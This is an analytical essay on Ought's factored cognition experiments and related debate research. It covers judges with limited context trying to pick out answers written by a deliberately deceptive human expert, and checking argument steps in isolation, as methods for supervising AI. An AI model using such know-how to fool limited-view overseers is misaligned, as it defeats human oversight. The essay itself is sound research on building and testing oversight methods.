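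Poor reading or a failure to understand the purpose of the exercise probably didn't cause the overhead. People who work at OpenAI or MIRI can presumably answer SAT reading questions, and Stuhlmüller later confirmed that Ought's small experiments used people who knew the research behind them. Lack of ability was a possible explanation for poor results in the relay, where some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone.

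The participants were still beginners at decomposition. Someone who attended every session had at most seven hours of practice, including the discussions. The rules also changed as they learned. In early internal trials, Ought had asked people to hold back, for instance by leaving some of their time unused or limiting how many pointers they opened. It later let them do anything Mosaic allowed. Stuhlmüller said the experiments aimed to get feedback on the set-up, which changed a lot from week to week. The seven sessions therefore can't be treated as repeated measurements of the same thing, and Ought gave no figures on whether participants were getting faster.

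An overhead of 12 or even 24 times also isn't a serious objection to the wider plan, in which a trained model would eventually replace the tree. But an overhead that keeps growing as the questions get harder would damage the plan.

If people can always split a task that takes twice as long into two tasks of the original size, with negligible extra work, labour doubles along with solo time and an overhead of 12 stays at 12. If each doubling instead requires another level of three-way splitting, labour roughly triples each time. After four doublings, a 10-minute question has become a task of 2 hours and 40 minutes. Solo time has grown 16-fold but labour has grown 81-fold, so the overhead has risen from 12 to about 60, and it will keep rising with further doublings.

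The execution explanation fits the first pattern better, and the barrier explanation fits the second. Mosaic's reading questions were all about the same size, so they provide no way to distinguish the two explanations. To find out, Ought would have needed the same trained group to work on questions of increasing length under fixed rules, with enough time to finish every tree. Instead, it switched to factored evaluation in March 2019.

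## Judges who could read only 650 characters

From March 2019, Ought's participants judged answers that other people had written. A judge saw two answers to a question about a text, one honest and one deceptive, and had to pick the honest one after reading at most 650 characters (roughly a hundred words). By October, Ought had not shown that judges could do this reliably, although it had far more labour than in 2018.

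Ought made the switch partly because factored generation needed extremely large trees. That need is probably the clearest result of its work on the method, but it fits either explanation for failure. The trees may have been large because participants split the work badly, or because the work really has that many pieces.

### The rules

The root question was what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts read the whole review and each wrote an answer. As Stuhlmüller explained in June 2019, Ought told one expert to be as accurate and honest as possible, and the other to write something plausible that anyone who had read the whole text would clearly see was wrong. Ought rewarded malicious experts for fooling the judge, but gave honest experts no reward for winning and relied on them to do the right thing.

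The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Both experts answered each question, and the malicious expert could lie again. A different judge then chose between the two new answers under the same limits of 650 characters and six questions. This continued until a judge felt able to choose without asking anything. Each choice then went back to the judge who had asked the question.

Experts could lie about anything except the wording of the text and where each quotation appeared in it. Suppose a review contains the sentence "fans will call this a masterpiece, and they will be wrong". The malicious expert can truthfully quote the words "a masterpiece". The honest expert can quote the rest of the sentence, and the judge knows that the two quotations belong together because neither expert can lie about their positions.

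Ought wanted judges to pick the honest answer however strong the malicious expert was. People may not think of the best possible deception, so a judge's success against an ordinary liar is weak evidence. Rohin Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter that Ought therefore gave the malicious expert many advantages that the honest one lacked, to simulate a much more powerful opponent. This makes success more impressive but failure harder to interpret. A wrong verdict in the 2019 experiments could mean that decomposition had failed, or only that the malicious expert had won because of those advantages. The 2018 experiments didn't have this ambiguity, because everyone in the tree was trying to help.

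### A round about a ship made of ice

Stuhlmüller demonstrated the game with a Wikipedia article instead of a music review. The article was about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The root question was whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. One expert answered that it had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who knows nothing about the project.

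The root judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other. The reply is that the television programme MythBusters proved people can build a boat from pykrete, which seems to support the view that the carrier could have worked. The judge then asks how strong this argument is.

That question goes to a new judge, who again sees two answers. One is that the argument is strong, and the other is that certain claims refute it. This judge can't assess the claims directly either, so they ask two narrower questions: whether a particular claim would refute the argument if true, and whether it is true.

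A third judge considers the claim that the MythBusters team didn't think pykrete would work at full scale, and gets two answers with different quotations from the article. In the first, the team found that pykrete was bulletproof, and in the second, the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The third judge can see that only the second quotation bears on the claim, and chooses it without knowing anything else about Project Habakkuk. The judge above can now reject the boat argument as weak, and the root judge has a reason to prefer the answer about fundamental problems.

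This example works well because a single fact, which the article states in a sentence or two, settles the dispute. It also depends on someone thinking to ask about scale. If the second judge had asked only whether the MythBusters team built a boat, both experts could truthfully have said yes, and the weak argument would have gone unrefuted.

### Sixty participants and no win rate

Ought used volunteers in 2018, but by mid-2019 it was recruiting contractors at $25 an hour. It wanted people who would take part for 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because it expected them to need time to build skill. By October, more than 60 participants were working a total of more than 150 hours a week on the experiments. One such week involved about 1.5 times as much labour as the whole relay and all seven Mosaic reading sessions combined.

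Ought wrote that it had not "yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably" on these reading questions. It didn't report how often judges chose the honest answer or how many trees finished. Its wording is compatible with judges being right 55% of the time, which would make the game close to useless because a coin toss is right half the time. It is also compatible with 90%, which would make the method promising but still too error-prone for serious use.

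Ought reported that participants made avoidable mistakes however skilled or well trained they were. They would misread a question or a passage and then write or select a wrong answer. In this game, one such mistake can decide the result, because a judge higher up has no independent way to check the verdict from below. In the Habakkuk round, if a third judge had misread the quotation about the small boat, the malicious expert would have won through that mistake rather than through the lie.

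Ought's remedy was ensembling, in which several people do the same sub-task and vote on the answer. This should remove many careless errors, though it can't help much when a quotation misleads most readers in the same way. Having three people do every sub-task also triples the labour, and the trees were already too big.

### The tree that didn't finish

Ought had hoped that switching to evaluation would avoid large trees, but evaluation produced them too. In the most extreme case, participants worked on one tree for more than two months without reaching a verdict on the root question. They asked 42 sub-questions, and 22 people worked on 195 assignments.

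The tree took two months, but much of that time was probably spent waiting, because participants worked remotely and took turns whenever it suited them. The tree averaged about three assignments a day. Even at half an hour each, the 195 assignments would have taken just under 100 hours, or two-thirds of what Ought's participants worked in a single week by October.

The number of sub-questions is a more serious matter. If every judge uses all six questions, there are 6 sub-questions on the first level, 36 on the second and 216 on the third. The first two levels contain 42 in total, the same number as Ought's unfinished tree. That tree was probably less regular, with some branches going deeper and others stopping early, but the calculation shows that two levels are enough to reach that size. A full third level would have brought the total to 258.

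The rules also gave judges little reason to stop. An unsure judge could risk being wrong or ask another question and leave the work to someone else, and asking was the safer choice for a conscientious judge. As Ought described the game, it limited what each judge could read and ask, but not the size of the whole tree. An overall budget would have made the trees finish, but it would also have forced judges to decide on less information, so some of the unfinished trees would have ended in wrong answers.

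The tree also didn't isolate people very well. The 22 participants did 195 assignments, about nine each on average. Repeat assignments were harmless for experts, who had read the text anyway, but a judge who returned to the same tree several times could have learned much more about the review than 650 characters contain. Even with that possible help, the group didn't reach a verdict.

### Strategies for asking questions

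A judge in this game needs a strategy for deciding what to ask. Ought originally assumed that if it set the rules and gave players feedback, good strategies would emerge as more people tried to win. Some interesting tactics emerged, but many depended on the particular rules or on the way Pitchfork reviews are written. Ought wanted strategies that would also work on open-ended questions about topics like policy or medicine.

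In October 2019, it listed four candidates:

- **Claim Validation**, by Erol Can Akbaba. The judge splits each answer into separate claims and asks the experts for evidence for each one, along with arguments about whose evidence is better.
- **Malicious Credences**, by Liam Donovan. The experts state how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of each are likely to mislead. They also provide the evidence that should most help the judge.
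- **What procedure should I use?**, by Paul Christiano and William Saunders. The judge always asks the experts how to decide between the two answers, and then follows the procedure.
- **Factored Justification**, by Saunders, which Ought grouped with Mati Roy's similar Factored Explanation. Each answer comes with a complete argument, laid out in levels in a standard format, and the judges check the two arguments.

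Claim Validation is the easiest strategy to imagine using outside music reviews, and Shah uses something very like it as an example of a strategy that could carry over to other subjects. Its weakness is that an answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. In the Habakkuk example, somebody really did build a boat from pykrete. The problem is what the answer leaves out, and checking claims one at a time doesn't help a judge notice that.

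Malicious Credences tries to expose omissions by asking where the deception is likely to be. But the malicious expert can also give confident numbers and call the honest answer misleading. The judge then needs a way to test two conflicting sets of warnings.

Christiano and Saunders avoid the need for a clever judge by having the experts supply the procedure for deciding between their answers. The experts know what the text contains and therefore what would settle the question, but the malicious expert will recommend a procedure that favours the wrong answer. Somebody has to choose between the two procedures, and if that person also asks the experts how to choose, the same problem recurs. The strategy works only if procedures eventually become easier to judge than the original answers.

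With Factored Justification, the judges no longer have to think of good questions, because the expert lays out the whole argument before anyone examines it. The size of the tree is also known from the start. But the expert must anticipate every doubt a judge might have.

Ought thought that none of the four was sufficient on its own, but that all contained "seeds for promising future strategies". It didn't report separate results for each, so there is no evidence about which was best.

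### Following a single branch

Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch to get trees to finish. In it, the honest and malicious experts agree on one path down the tree to explore, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else.

Following only one branch at each level of a three-level tree cuts the number of sub-questions that judges have to settle from 258 to three. The judges along that path still ask up to 18 questions between them, but the experts settle all but three by conceding.

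Shah compares the rule to debate, which also follows one line of argument. In the debate about prime numbers, if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent can attack it. Similarly, Most Interesting Branch works for album reviews only if the malicious answer clearly fails on some branch and the honest expert recognises that branch. The second condition was a serious problem in OpenAI's later debate experiments, because equally competent opponents often couldn't locate the flaw in a false argument.

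The rule suits the Habakkuk dispute because the honest expert can concede that the boat floated and that pykrete was bulletproof, and contest only whether the idea would work at scale. An album review may not contain a single point that settles the dispute. Suppose the reviewer admires the production, finds the lyrics lazy and prefers the band's previous record. The honest answer is that the reviewer is disappointed, and the malicious answer is that the reviewer likes the album with some reservations. Every remark is compatible with both answers, and the right one depends on how much weight the reviewer gives to each remark. If the experts explore only the branch about lyrics and concede the rest, the judge could easily miss that weighting.

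The rule also requires the two opposing experts to agree on which branch to explore. The malicious expert would rather explore a branch where the evidence is unclear, and has no reason to accept the one where the lie is easiest to expose. Ought didn't explain what happened when the experts disagreed.

Under this rule, how much the experimenters learn from a finished tree therefore depends on the malicious expert's skill. If the expert reliably finds the weakest point in the honest case and the judges still get the answer right, the judges would probably have handled the other branches too. The experimenters learn very little about the rest of the tree when the expert picks a poor branch.

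### Inexperience, or no good strategies to find?

Ought mostly blamed the way it had organised the search. Its participants had thought about strategies only now and then, and if all 60 were active at once, 150 hours a week is only about two and a half hours each. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on strategies, and that a background in probability and logic would help. Its software, Mosaic, was also a poor fit because it had been built for producing answers, and Ought had started work on a replacement.

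The size of the trees is another reason not to conclude much from the lack of strategies. People improve at a game by learning which moves worked, but a judge who asks a question deep in a tree doesn't learn whether it was a good one until the branches above it are resolved. In the two-month tree, the participants never found out. With feedback that late or missing entirely, they were unlikely to develop strategies.

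But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because Ought found that its own employees also struggled to come up with good strategies. Christiano had helped invent both amplification and debate, and the strategy he devised with Saunders was still insufficient. The judges only had to find out what a reviewer thought of an album, and Christiano regarded the character limit as a warm-up for harder cases, in which experts know things that they can't explain to a judge in any reasonable time.

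Later evidence also suggests, though weakly, that poor questions were at most part of the problem. Ought's own staff wrote the arguments for its next experiment, so participants didn't have to invent questions, but judges still disagreed widely about whether individual steps were sound (Ought 2020).

Looking back in August 2022, Ought said that when its experiments failed, it was hard to tell whether the method didn't solve the problem or a simpler task would have tested it better. It described its findings as brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task. That description fits the 2019 game, in which the rules, the players' incentives and the subject matter could each have caused a failure.

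Dozens of paid participants had months to find good strategies and didn't, which counts against one part of Ought's hypothesis, the claim that people can find a decomposition while working under the same restrictions as everyone else. Good strategies are probably not easy to pick up through play. The failure is much weaker evidence that none exist, because participants worked part-time for only a few months and got feedback late. Shah considered the experiments too exploratory to support any big lessons, but concluded from the difficulty that training the people who supervise AI systems is particularly important.

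In June, Stuhlmüller hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for limited sets of questions. By October, Ought had stopped waiting for participants to discover strategies. Its employees would devise them instead, starting with tests of single-layer trees.

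## Checking arguments about film reviews one step at a time

In Ought's last factored evaluation experiment, its employees wrote short arguments in advance, so it no longer relied on judges to ask good questions. Each judge checked one step without seeing the rest. The judges could tell some true claims from false ones, but they disagreed widely, and Ought couldn't show that dividing an argument into more steps improved the verdicts.

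William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. They reported many more numbers than Ought had for its earlier experiments and released the full dataset, so readers can check how much the results support.

### How a claim tree works

Each argument concerned a review from the film critic Roger Ebert's website. An expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Ought used the expert's opinion as the correct answer when scoring the judges.

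The expert then built a claim tree to support the root claim, even if that claim was false. In the fullest version, subclaims supported the root claim, and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which could only be more quotations, for instance to show that the first expert had taken a remark out of context.

Each tree came in three versions:

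- **Depth 0:** the root claim alone.
- **Depth 1:** the root claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and up to 200 characters of rebuttals.
- **Depth 2:** the root claim, its subclaims, quotations for each subclaim, and rebuttals.

A depth-2 tree with three subclaims has four steps. For each subclaim, some judges read only that subclaim and its quotations, and estimate from 0% to 100% how likely it is to be true. In the fourth step, other judges read the root claim and the three subclaims, and estimate how likely the root claim is if all three subclaims are true. No judge reads the whole argument, so this is a stricter test of decomposition than debate, in which the judge usually reads everything the debaters write.

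Ought combined the steps with a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counts as true only if the judges consider every step likely to be valid. Suppose they rate the three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%, but give the step from the subclaims to the root claim only 30%. The tree fails because the judges doubt that the root claim follows from the subclaims, even if all three are true. The rule suited Ought, which cared more about rejecting false claims than about accepting true ones.

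At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates into one number by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges more influence. Ought counted the step as valid if the result was above a chosen threshold.

### Results at three depths

Ought built 51 trees and said it restricted its analysis to the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them on depth-2 trees.

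Participants could not tell from a root claim alone whether it was true. At depth 0, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When Ought asked them to guess true or false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, which is consistent with chance.

The table shows the judges' results with the best settings Ought found. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.

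| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2 the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim unread would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

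These figures are also biased upward, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. The depth-0 judges had no evidence, yet their fitted accuracy was 0.55, which gives an idea of how much such fitting can achieve by itself. The depth-2 accuracy is only about one and a half standard errors higher, so the table alone is weak evidence that the arguments helped.

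Other settings gave worse results. Ought reported three more for depth 2:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A researcher who had to choose these settings in advance might well have picked something like the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With those settings, the judges were right about 29 of 49 claims, and coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in eight.

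The evidence that the judges noticed bad steps is somewhat better. Ought took the 25th percentile of the estimates for each depth-2 step, then found the lowest of these values in each tree. It was below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false root claims, but in only one of the 24 with true ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although Ought may also have chosen the 25% cut-off after seeing the data. A very weak step was therefore a good sign that the root claim was false, but sixteen of the false claims had no step that weak.

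### Whether depth helped

Under the factored cognition hypothesis, deeper trees should work better because each step gets easier. Ought hoped to eventually show this with depth-5 trees and with claims about entire collections of books.

The experiment didn't confirm the prediction. The judges were right about 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. With three more correct verdicts, depth 1 would have been ahead. If the two sets are treated as separate samples, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, and reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take roughly 1,600 trees at each depth. Ought acknowledged that its results don't show whether the two depths differ.

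Depth 2 should also have had an advantage. The experts were told to write claims that depth-2 trees would support best. Judges on the last step of a depth-2 tree could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, whereas depth-1 judges got 200 of each. Some of the extra characters were standard wording with no new information, so the real difference was smaller. Depth 2 did not clearly win, and even if it had, the win would have been hard to credit to decomposition alone.

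Depth may still be useful. Depths 1 and 2 may be too close together, as Ought suggested, and a test on 49 short arguments could easily miss a moderate improvement. The experiments do "not seem very conclusive", as Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, commented under Evans's announcement.

The flaws Ought itself listed are further reasons for caution. The same employee wrote each claim and its tree, knowing the purpose of the experiment. The claims also stayed close to the text, because small trees can't support much inference, so the results may be weak evidence about harder claims. Ought hadn't checked whether its experts argued less well for false claims than for true ones. If they did, judges could have rejected false claims because they were badly argued, and better arguments for those claims would have fooled the judges.

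Isolation was also imperfect, as in the earlier experiments, because many participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this through scheduling and excluded judgments from people who said they had learned too much. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree. Ought also changed the instructions slightly during the experiment but thought this had little effect.

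Steps also received different numbers of judgments. This matters for the best depth-2 setting, which used the 1st percentile, almost the same as taking the lowest estimate. A step with more judges therefore had more chances to fail.

### How errors add up

Under the weakest-link rule, a whole tree is much less likely to pass than any one of its steps. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. Suppose each step in the tree of a true claim passes with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. The whole tree then passes with probability *p*⁴·². Since the judges accepted 42% of true claims,

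*p*⁴·² = 0.42, so *p* ≈ 0.81.

The judges could therefore have passed about 80% of these steps and still rejected more than half of the true claims. To accept 90% of true claims, they would have needed to pass 97.5% of the steps.

The problem gets worse with depth. An average of 4.2 steps means about 3.2 subclaims per tree, plus the step from the subclaims to the root claim. If every subclaim in a deeper tree had 3.2 subclaims of its own, the numbers would be as follows:

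| Depth | Steps | True claims accepted if each step passes 81% of the time | Step pass rate needed to accept 90% of true claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 | 42% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 14 | 5% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 47 | under 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 152 | practically none | 99.93% |

The third column assumes that steps get no easier as trees get deeper. This is too pessimistic, because decomposition is meant to make steps easier. But judges will accept more true claims in deeper trees only if their failure rate per step falls faster than the number of steps grows. To keep accepting 42% of true claims at depth 5, they would have to cut their failure rate on these steps from 19% to about 0.6%.

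The experiment doesn't reliably show whether that is possible. At depth 1, where there is only one step, it passed for 36% of true claims. This rate isn't comparable with the 81% at depth 2, because the depth-1 setting was a 69% threshold at the 30th percentile and the depth-2 setting was a 23% threshold at the 1st percentile.

The 81% estimate also assumes that steps failed independently, which they probably didn't, because the steps in a tree shared an author, a review and often some judges. If failures clustered in certain trees, the average pass rate for a step could be lower than 81% even though 42% of trees passed. Clustering would also help deep trees, because each extra step would add fewer new failures.

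According to the barrier explanation, effort and error grow faster than the range of problems the tree can handle. The weakest-link rule shows one way this could happen, but part of the problem comes from the rule itself, under which judges rejected a claim over a single doubtful step. A group that sent the step back to the expert for clarification would probably reject fewer true claims, although it would also give a dishonest expert another chance to persuade the judges.

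### What more judges can fix

Ensembling, Ought's remedy for careless mistakes, relies on mathematics that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains his result. If all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right and make mistakes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

If each judge wrongly rejects a sound step 20% of the time, a majority of seven judges does so about 3% of the time. In a tree with 4.2 steps, that would raise the share of true claims accepted from 39% to 87%. Ought had 7.5 judgments per step at depth 2, enough to remove most careless mistakes if they were independent.

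But people can make the same mistake without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters often share evidence, concepts and background assumptions, and when these are misleading, many voters go wrong together. Ought's judges shared nearly everything relevant, because all the judges of a step read the same few hundred characters. If a quotation misleads 60% of its readers, a majority of seven judges is wrong 71% of the time, and adding more judges raises that error rate.

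In Ought's data, estimates for the same step varied widely, and for most steps the average was above 50%, even where the expert had considered the claim false. Averaging the estimates would therefore have meant accepting more false claims. This helps explain why the best depth-2 setting used the 1st percentile, which almost gave the most sceptical judge a veto.

A veto loses much of the benefit ensembling is supposed to provide, because one careless low estimate can cause a sound step to be rejected. Each depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, so there were many chances for such an error. The veto made Ought's judges harder to fool by making them much more likely to reject claims, which fits their record of accepting one false claim and rejecting fourteen true ones.

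Some of the disagreement may not have been error. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked people how likely one sentence is to be true given another, which is almost the same question Ought asked. They collected 50 ratings for each pair of sentences and kept 496 pairs after removing unreliable ratings. People broadly agreed on most pairs, but on about 20% the ratings formed two substantial groups, and new ratings tended to fall into the same groups. For instance, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

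More context didn't help either, since ratings in a second test varied more when people read a whole paragraph than when they read one sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski consider this test exploratory, partly because longer texts also take more effort to read.

Ought took the high variance to mean that its task wasn't clear enough, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Clearer instructions should help where judges understood the task differently, but neither they nor extra judges can do much where a sentence has two readings. Disagreement over such sentences isn't good evidence of a barrier to decomposition, though, since people who read the whole passage may also disagree.

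### Where the errors came from

To find out what went wrong, Ought reviewed the depth-2 trees using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It listed nine false positives (false claims that the judges accepted) and twelve false negatives (true claims that they rejected). The precision and accuracy Ought gives for the same setting imply eight false positives, but one tree makes little difference here.

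Many trees had more than one cause:

| Error | Cause | Trees | Ought's proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 | Rebuttals that make claims, better training |
| False positive | Individual steps were too complex | 8 | Practice, simpler steps in larger trees |
| False positive | Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Rebuttals that make claims, better training |
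| False positive | The root claim wasn't clearly false | 3 | Review of root claims |
| False positive | The rebuttals were badly chosen | 2 | Review of rebuttals |
| False negative | Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Deeper trees |
| False negative | The truth of the root claim was unclear | 5 | Review of root claims |
| False negative | The tree didn't give clear enough evidence | 3 | Review of trees |
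| False negative | The claim was ambiguous or badly defined | 3 | Review of trees |
| False negative | The subclaims were too specific | 3 | Review of trees |

Most of the twelve false negatives look fixable. Mistakes by the expert who built the tree contributed to eight. Indirect evidence, which Ought saw as a limit of small trees, contributed to six, but it was the only listed cause in just one. The other five also had an unclear root claim or a mistake by the expert. A second person checking each tree could have caught many of these problems, which fits the execution explanation well.

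The false positives, which were the mistakes Ought most wanted to avoid, are harder to attribute to carelessness. Complex steps contributed to eight of the nine. The main way to simplify a step is to split it, but that makes the tree larger and brings back the problem of accumulating errors.

One of them involved a film that China had banned. The false root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. The subclaims were roughly these:

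1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The argument sounds convincing, but it leaps from a fourth subclaim about the film to a root claim about the film's political statement. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A judge had to notice that none of the four subclaims justified this leap, while the first three drew attention to politics.

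The expert writing the rebuttal could do little to correct the mistake, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and a review doesn't list what the critic didn't say. If the expert had been allowed to write "the excitement is about the art, not the politics", the judges might have caught it. So at least part of the failure came from the quotation-only rule, not from dividing up the argument.

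Ought diagnosed these causes itself after the fact, and it hadn't tried any of the remedies.

### Evidence spread through a text

Some errors came from a more basic difficulty with short quotations. In Ought's description, a quotation *q* can make a false claim *S* look likely, while the full text *t* makes the claim very unlikely:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A rebuttal then has to cancel the effect of *q* in 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread throughout a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

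Ought's example is the claim that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations, slightly simplified, describe the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". A judge who reads only these quotations will probably picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Other remarks in the review make their age clear, such as that one is a college graduate, but Ought found it hard to condense these remarks into a short quotation.

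This case may have been easier than Ought thought. The review introduces the character Doc as the group's medic, and four paragraphs later it mentions that he trained at Stanford and used to be an aid worker. The expert only had to connect two fragments, totaling well under 200 characters, to show a judge that at least one member had left high school long ago.

Another of Ought's examples is harder. A reviewer describes a woman named Ruth who puts up with an old racist at work, a man revving a smoky truck in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her new book. You can't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. It is roughly 750 characters long, and any 200-character excerpt would lose most of the effect.

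An expert could add a subclaim that the reviewer writes about Ruth's troubles with sympathy, and support it with a quotation about each incident. Ought expected larger trees to handle such nuances this way. But the judges would then rely on the expert's description of the tone, and could check it only against fragments. If the expert were dishonest, the opponent would have to convey a different overall impression using fragments of the same size.

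Later work with language models suggests that spread-out evidence is a fairly mild problem for a reader who has the whole text. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, define the dispersion of evidence as

(other text between the first and last pieces of evidence) ÷ (all text that isn't evidence).

Dispersion is 0 if all the evidence is in one place, and 1 if the first piece is at the start of the document and the last is at the end. Four models answered 6,550 questions about long documents. With document length and other features held constant, the predicted score was only 1.1 percentage points lower when the evidence was fairly dispersed than when it was fairly concentrated. Longer documents lowered the score more when the evidence was dispersed, by 2.0 points instead of 1.1.

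These are correlations, and the models differ from Ought's judges in many ways. Still, the small effects make it more plausible that the judges' main difficulty was the context limit. A model with the whole document can combine remarks that are far apart, whereas in a claim tree somebody has to realise in advance that two remarks belong together and fit both into the same step.

People building automatic fact-checkers have run into the same difficulty. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system that checks whether source documents support an AI model's claims. It first compares each claim with separate chunks of the source. A second judge then reads the entire source, because evidence may be spread over several chunks and the surrounding text may overturn a verdict based on one of them. This judge uses the earlier verdicts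 only as hints about where to look. The approach is sensible when one judge can read everything, but factored cognition is meant for cases where that isn't possible.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found a way to give human judges evidence that was spread across a text they hadn't read. They used science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters and kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers. Each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations.

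The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest possible accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed. When judges heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the problem was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In only 4%, the problem was that the story merely implied the correct answer.

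This supports Ought's proposal to let experts write rebuttals in their own words. A debater can explain how two distant passages fit together, and the opponent can object if the explanation is wrong. But Michael and colleagues didn't test decomposition into isolated steps. One judge followed each whole debate, could ask questions, and read about 3,600 characters of argument on average. Each of Ought's judges saw a single step and read at most 600 characters. Most of the debaters also came from a university debate team. The higher accuracy could have come from freer explanations, from more skilled experts, or from letting one judge see the whole argument.

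## What comparisons the experiments lacked

Ought's own experiments are also hard to compare with each other. Between the SAT sessions and the judging game, Ought replaced volunteers with contractors, test passages with music reviews, and time limits with character limits. It also had participants choose between answers instead of producing them, and added an opponent who lied. The judges struggled, as the SAT groups had, and it isn't clear what held them back. If they had done far better, nobody could have said which of the five changes helped.

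Success in any of the four experiments would have shown that people can divide up at least one kind of reasoning. Failure had many possible causes, and the designs made it very hard for Ought to tell them apart.

### What Ought set out to learn

In December 2018, Ought called its experiments exploratory and said it wasn't aiming for "substantial evidence for or against the promise of factored cognition". It wanted to improve its apps, its strategies and its choice of questions, and to build intuition. It expected to keep exploring for at least a few more months, and possibly much longer. Its initial goals were to learn how to run an informative experiment and to get groups to reliably solve "simple" problems in pieces.

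One of Ought's goals for the first half of 2019 was to run more multi-user experiments and reach a point where it could gather substantial evidence. In October 2019, Ought listed this goal as done. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the update, in which Ought hadn't shown that judges were reliable and planned to go back to single-layer trees. Ought may have meant mainly that it had run more experiments, which it had. It had also assembled a board of ten academics to help make its experiments more rigorous, but it described the film-review experiment, published in January 2020, as exploratory too.

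In 2019, Stuhlmüller defended keeping the experiments small and changing them often. He thought it was easy to do busywork that provides no information about the real question, and that it would have been a mistake at any point to scale up instead of refining the set-up further. This is a sensible way to develop a method but a poor way to measure whether it works, because measurement requires keeping most things constant while changing one.

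Goldhaber reached a similar verdict on the relay. When a reader asked what larger question it was supposed to answer, he wrote of that question, "I don't think there's much to conclude". He said Ought had hoped to gauge how difficult this kind of collaboration is, and might have held competitions between teams to develop the best strategies if groups had found it easy. They didn't find it easy, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams, the software or something else.

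### Five missing comparisons

Ought could have tested each of Goldhaber's possible causes. Five comparisons would have largely distinguished the execution explanation from the barrier explanation.

The simplest missing comparison was to give the same people the whole task. In the film-review experiment, some participants could have read entire reviews and judged whether the root claims were true. Ought instead used one expert's opinion as the correct answer, so nobody knows how often ordinary readers would have agreed with the expert. They might have disagreed fairly often. When Ought went through 21 wrong verdicts, it found that the truth of the root claim was unclear in eight of them.

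The judges' best accuracy was 69%, against 51% for rejecting every claim. The significance of that gain depends on how accurate people would be after reading the whole review. If they were right 85% of the time, decomposition would have produced 18 of a possible 34 percentage points of improvement, or about half. If they were right 98% of the time, it would have produced 18 of 47 points, or less than 40%.

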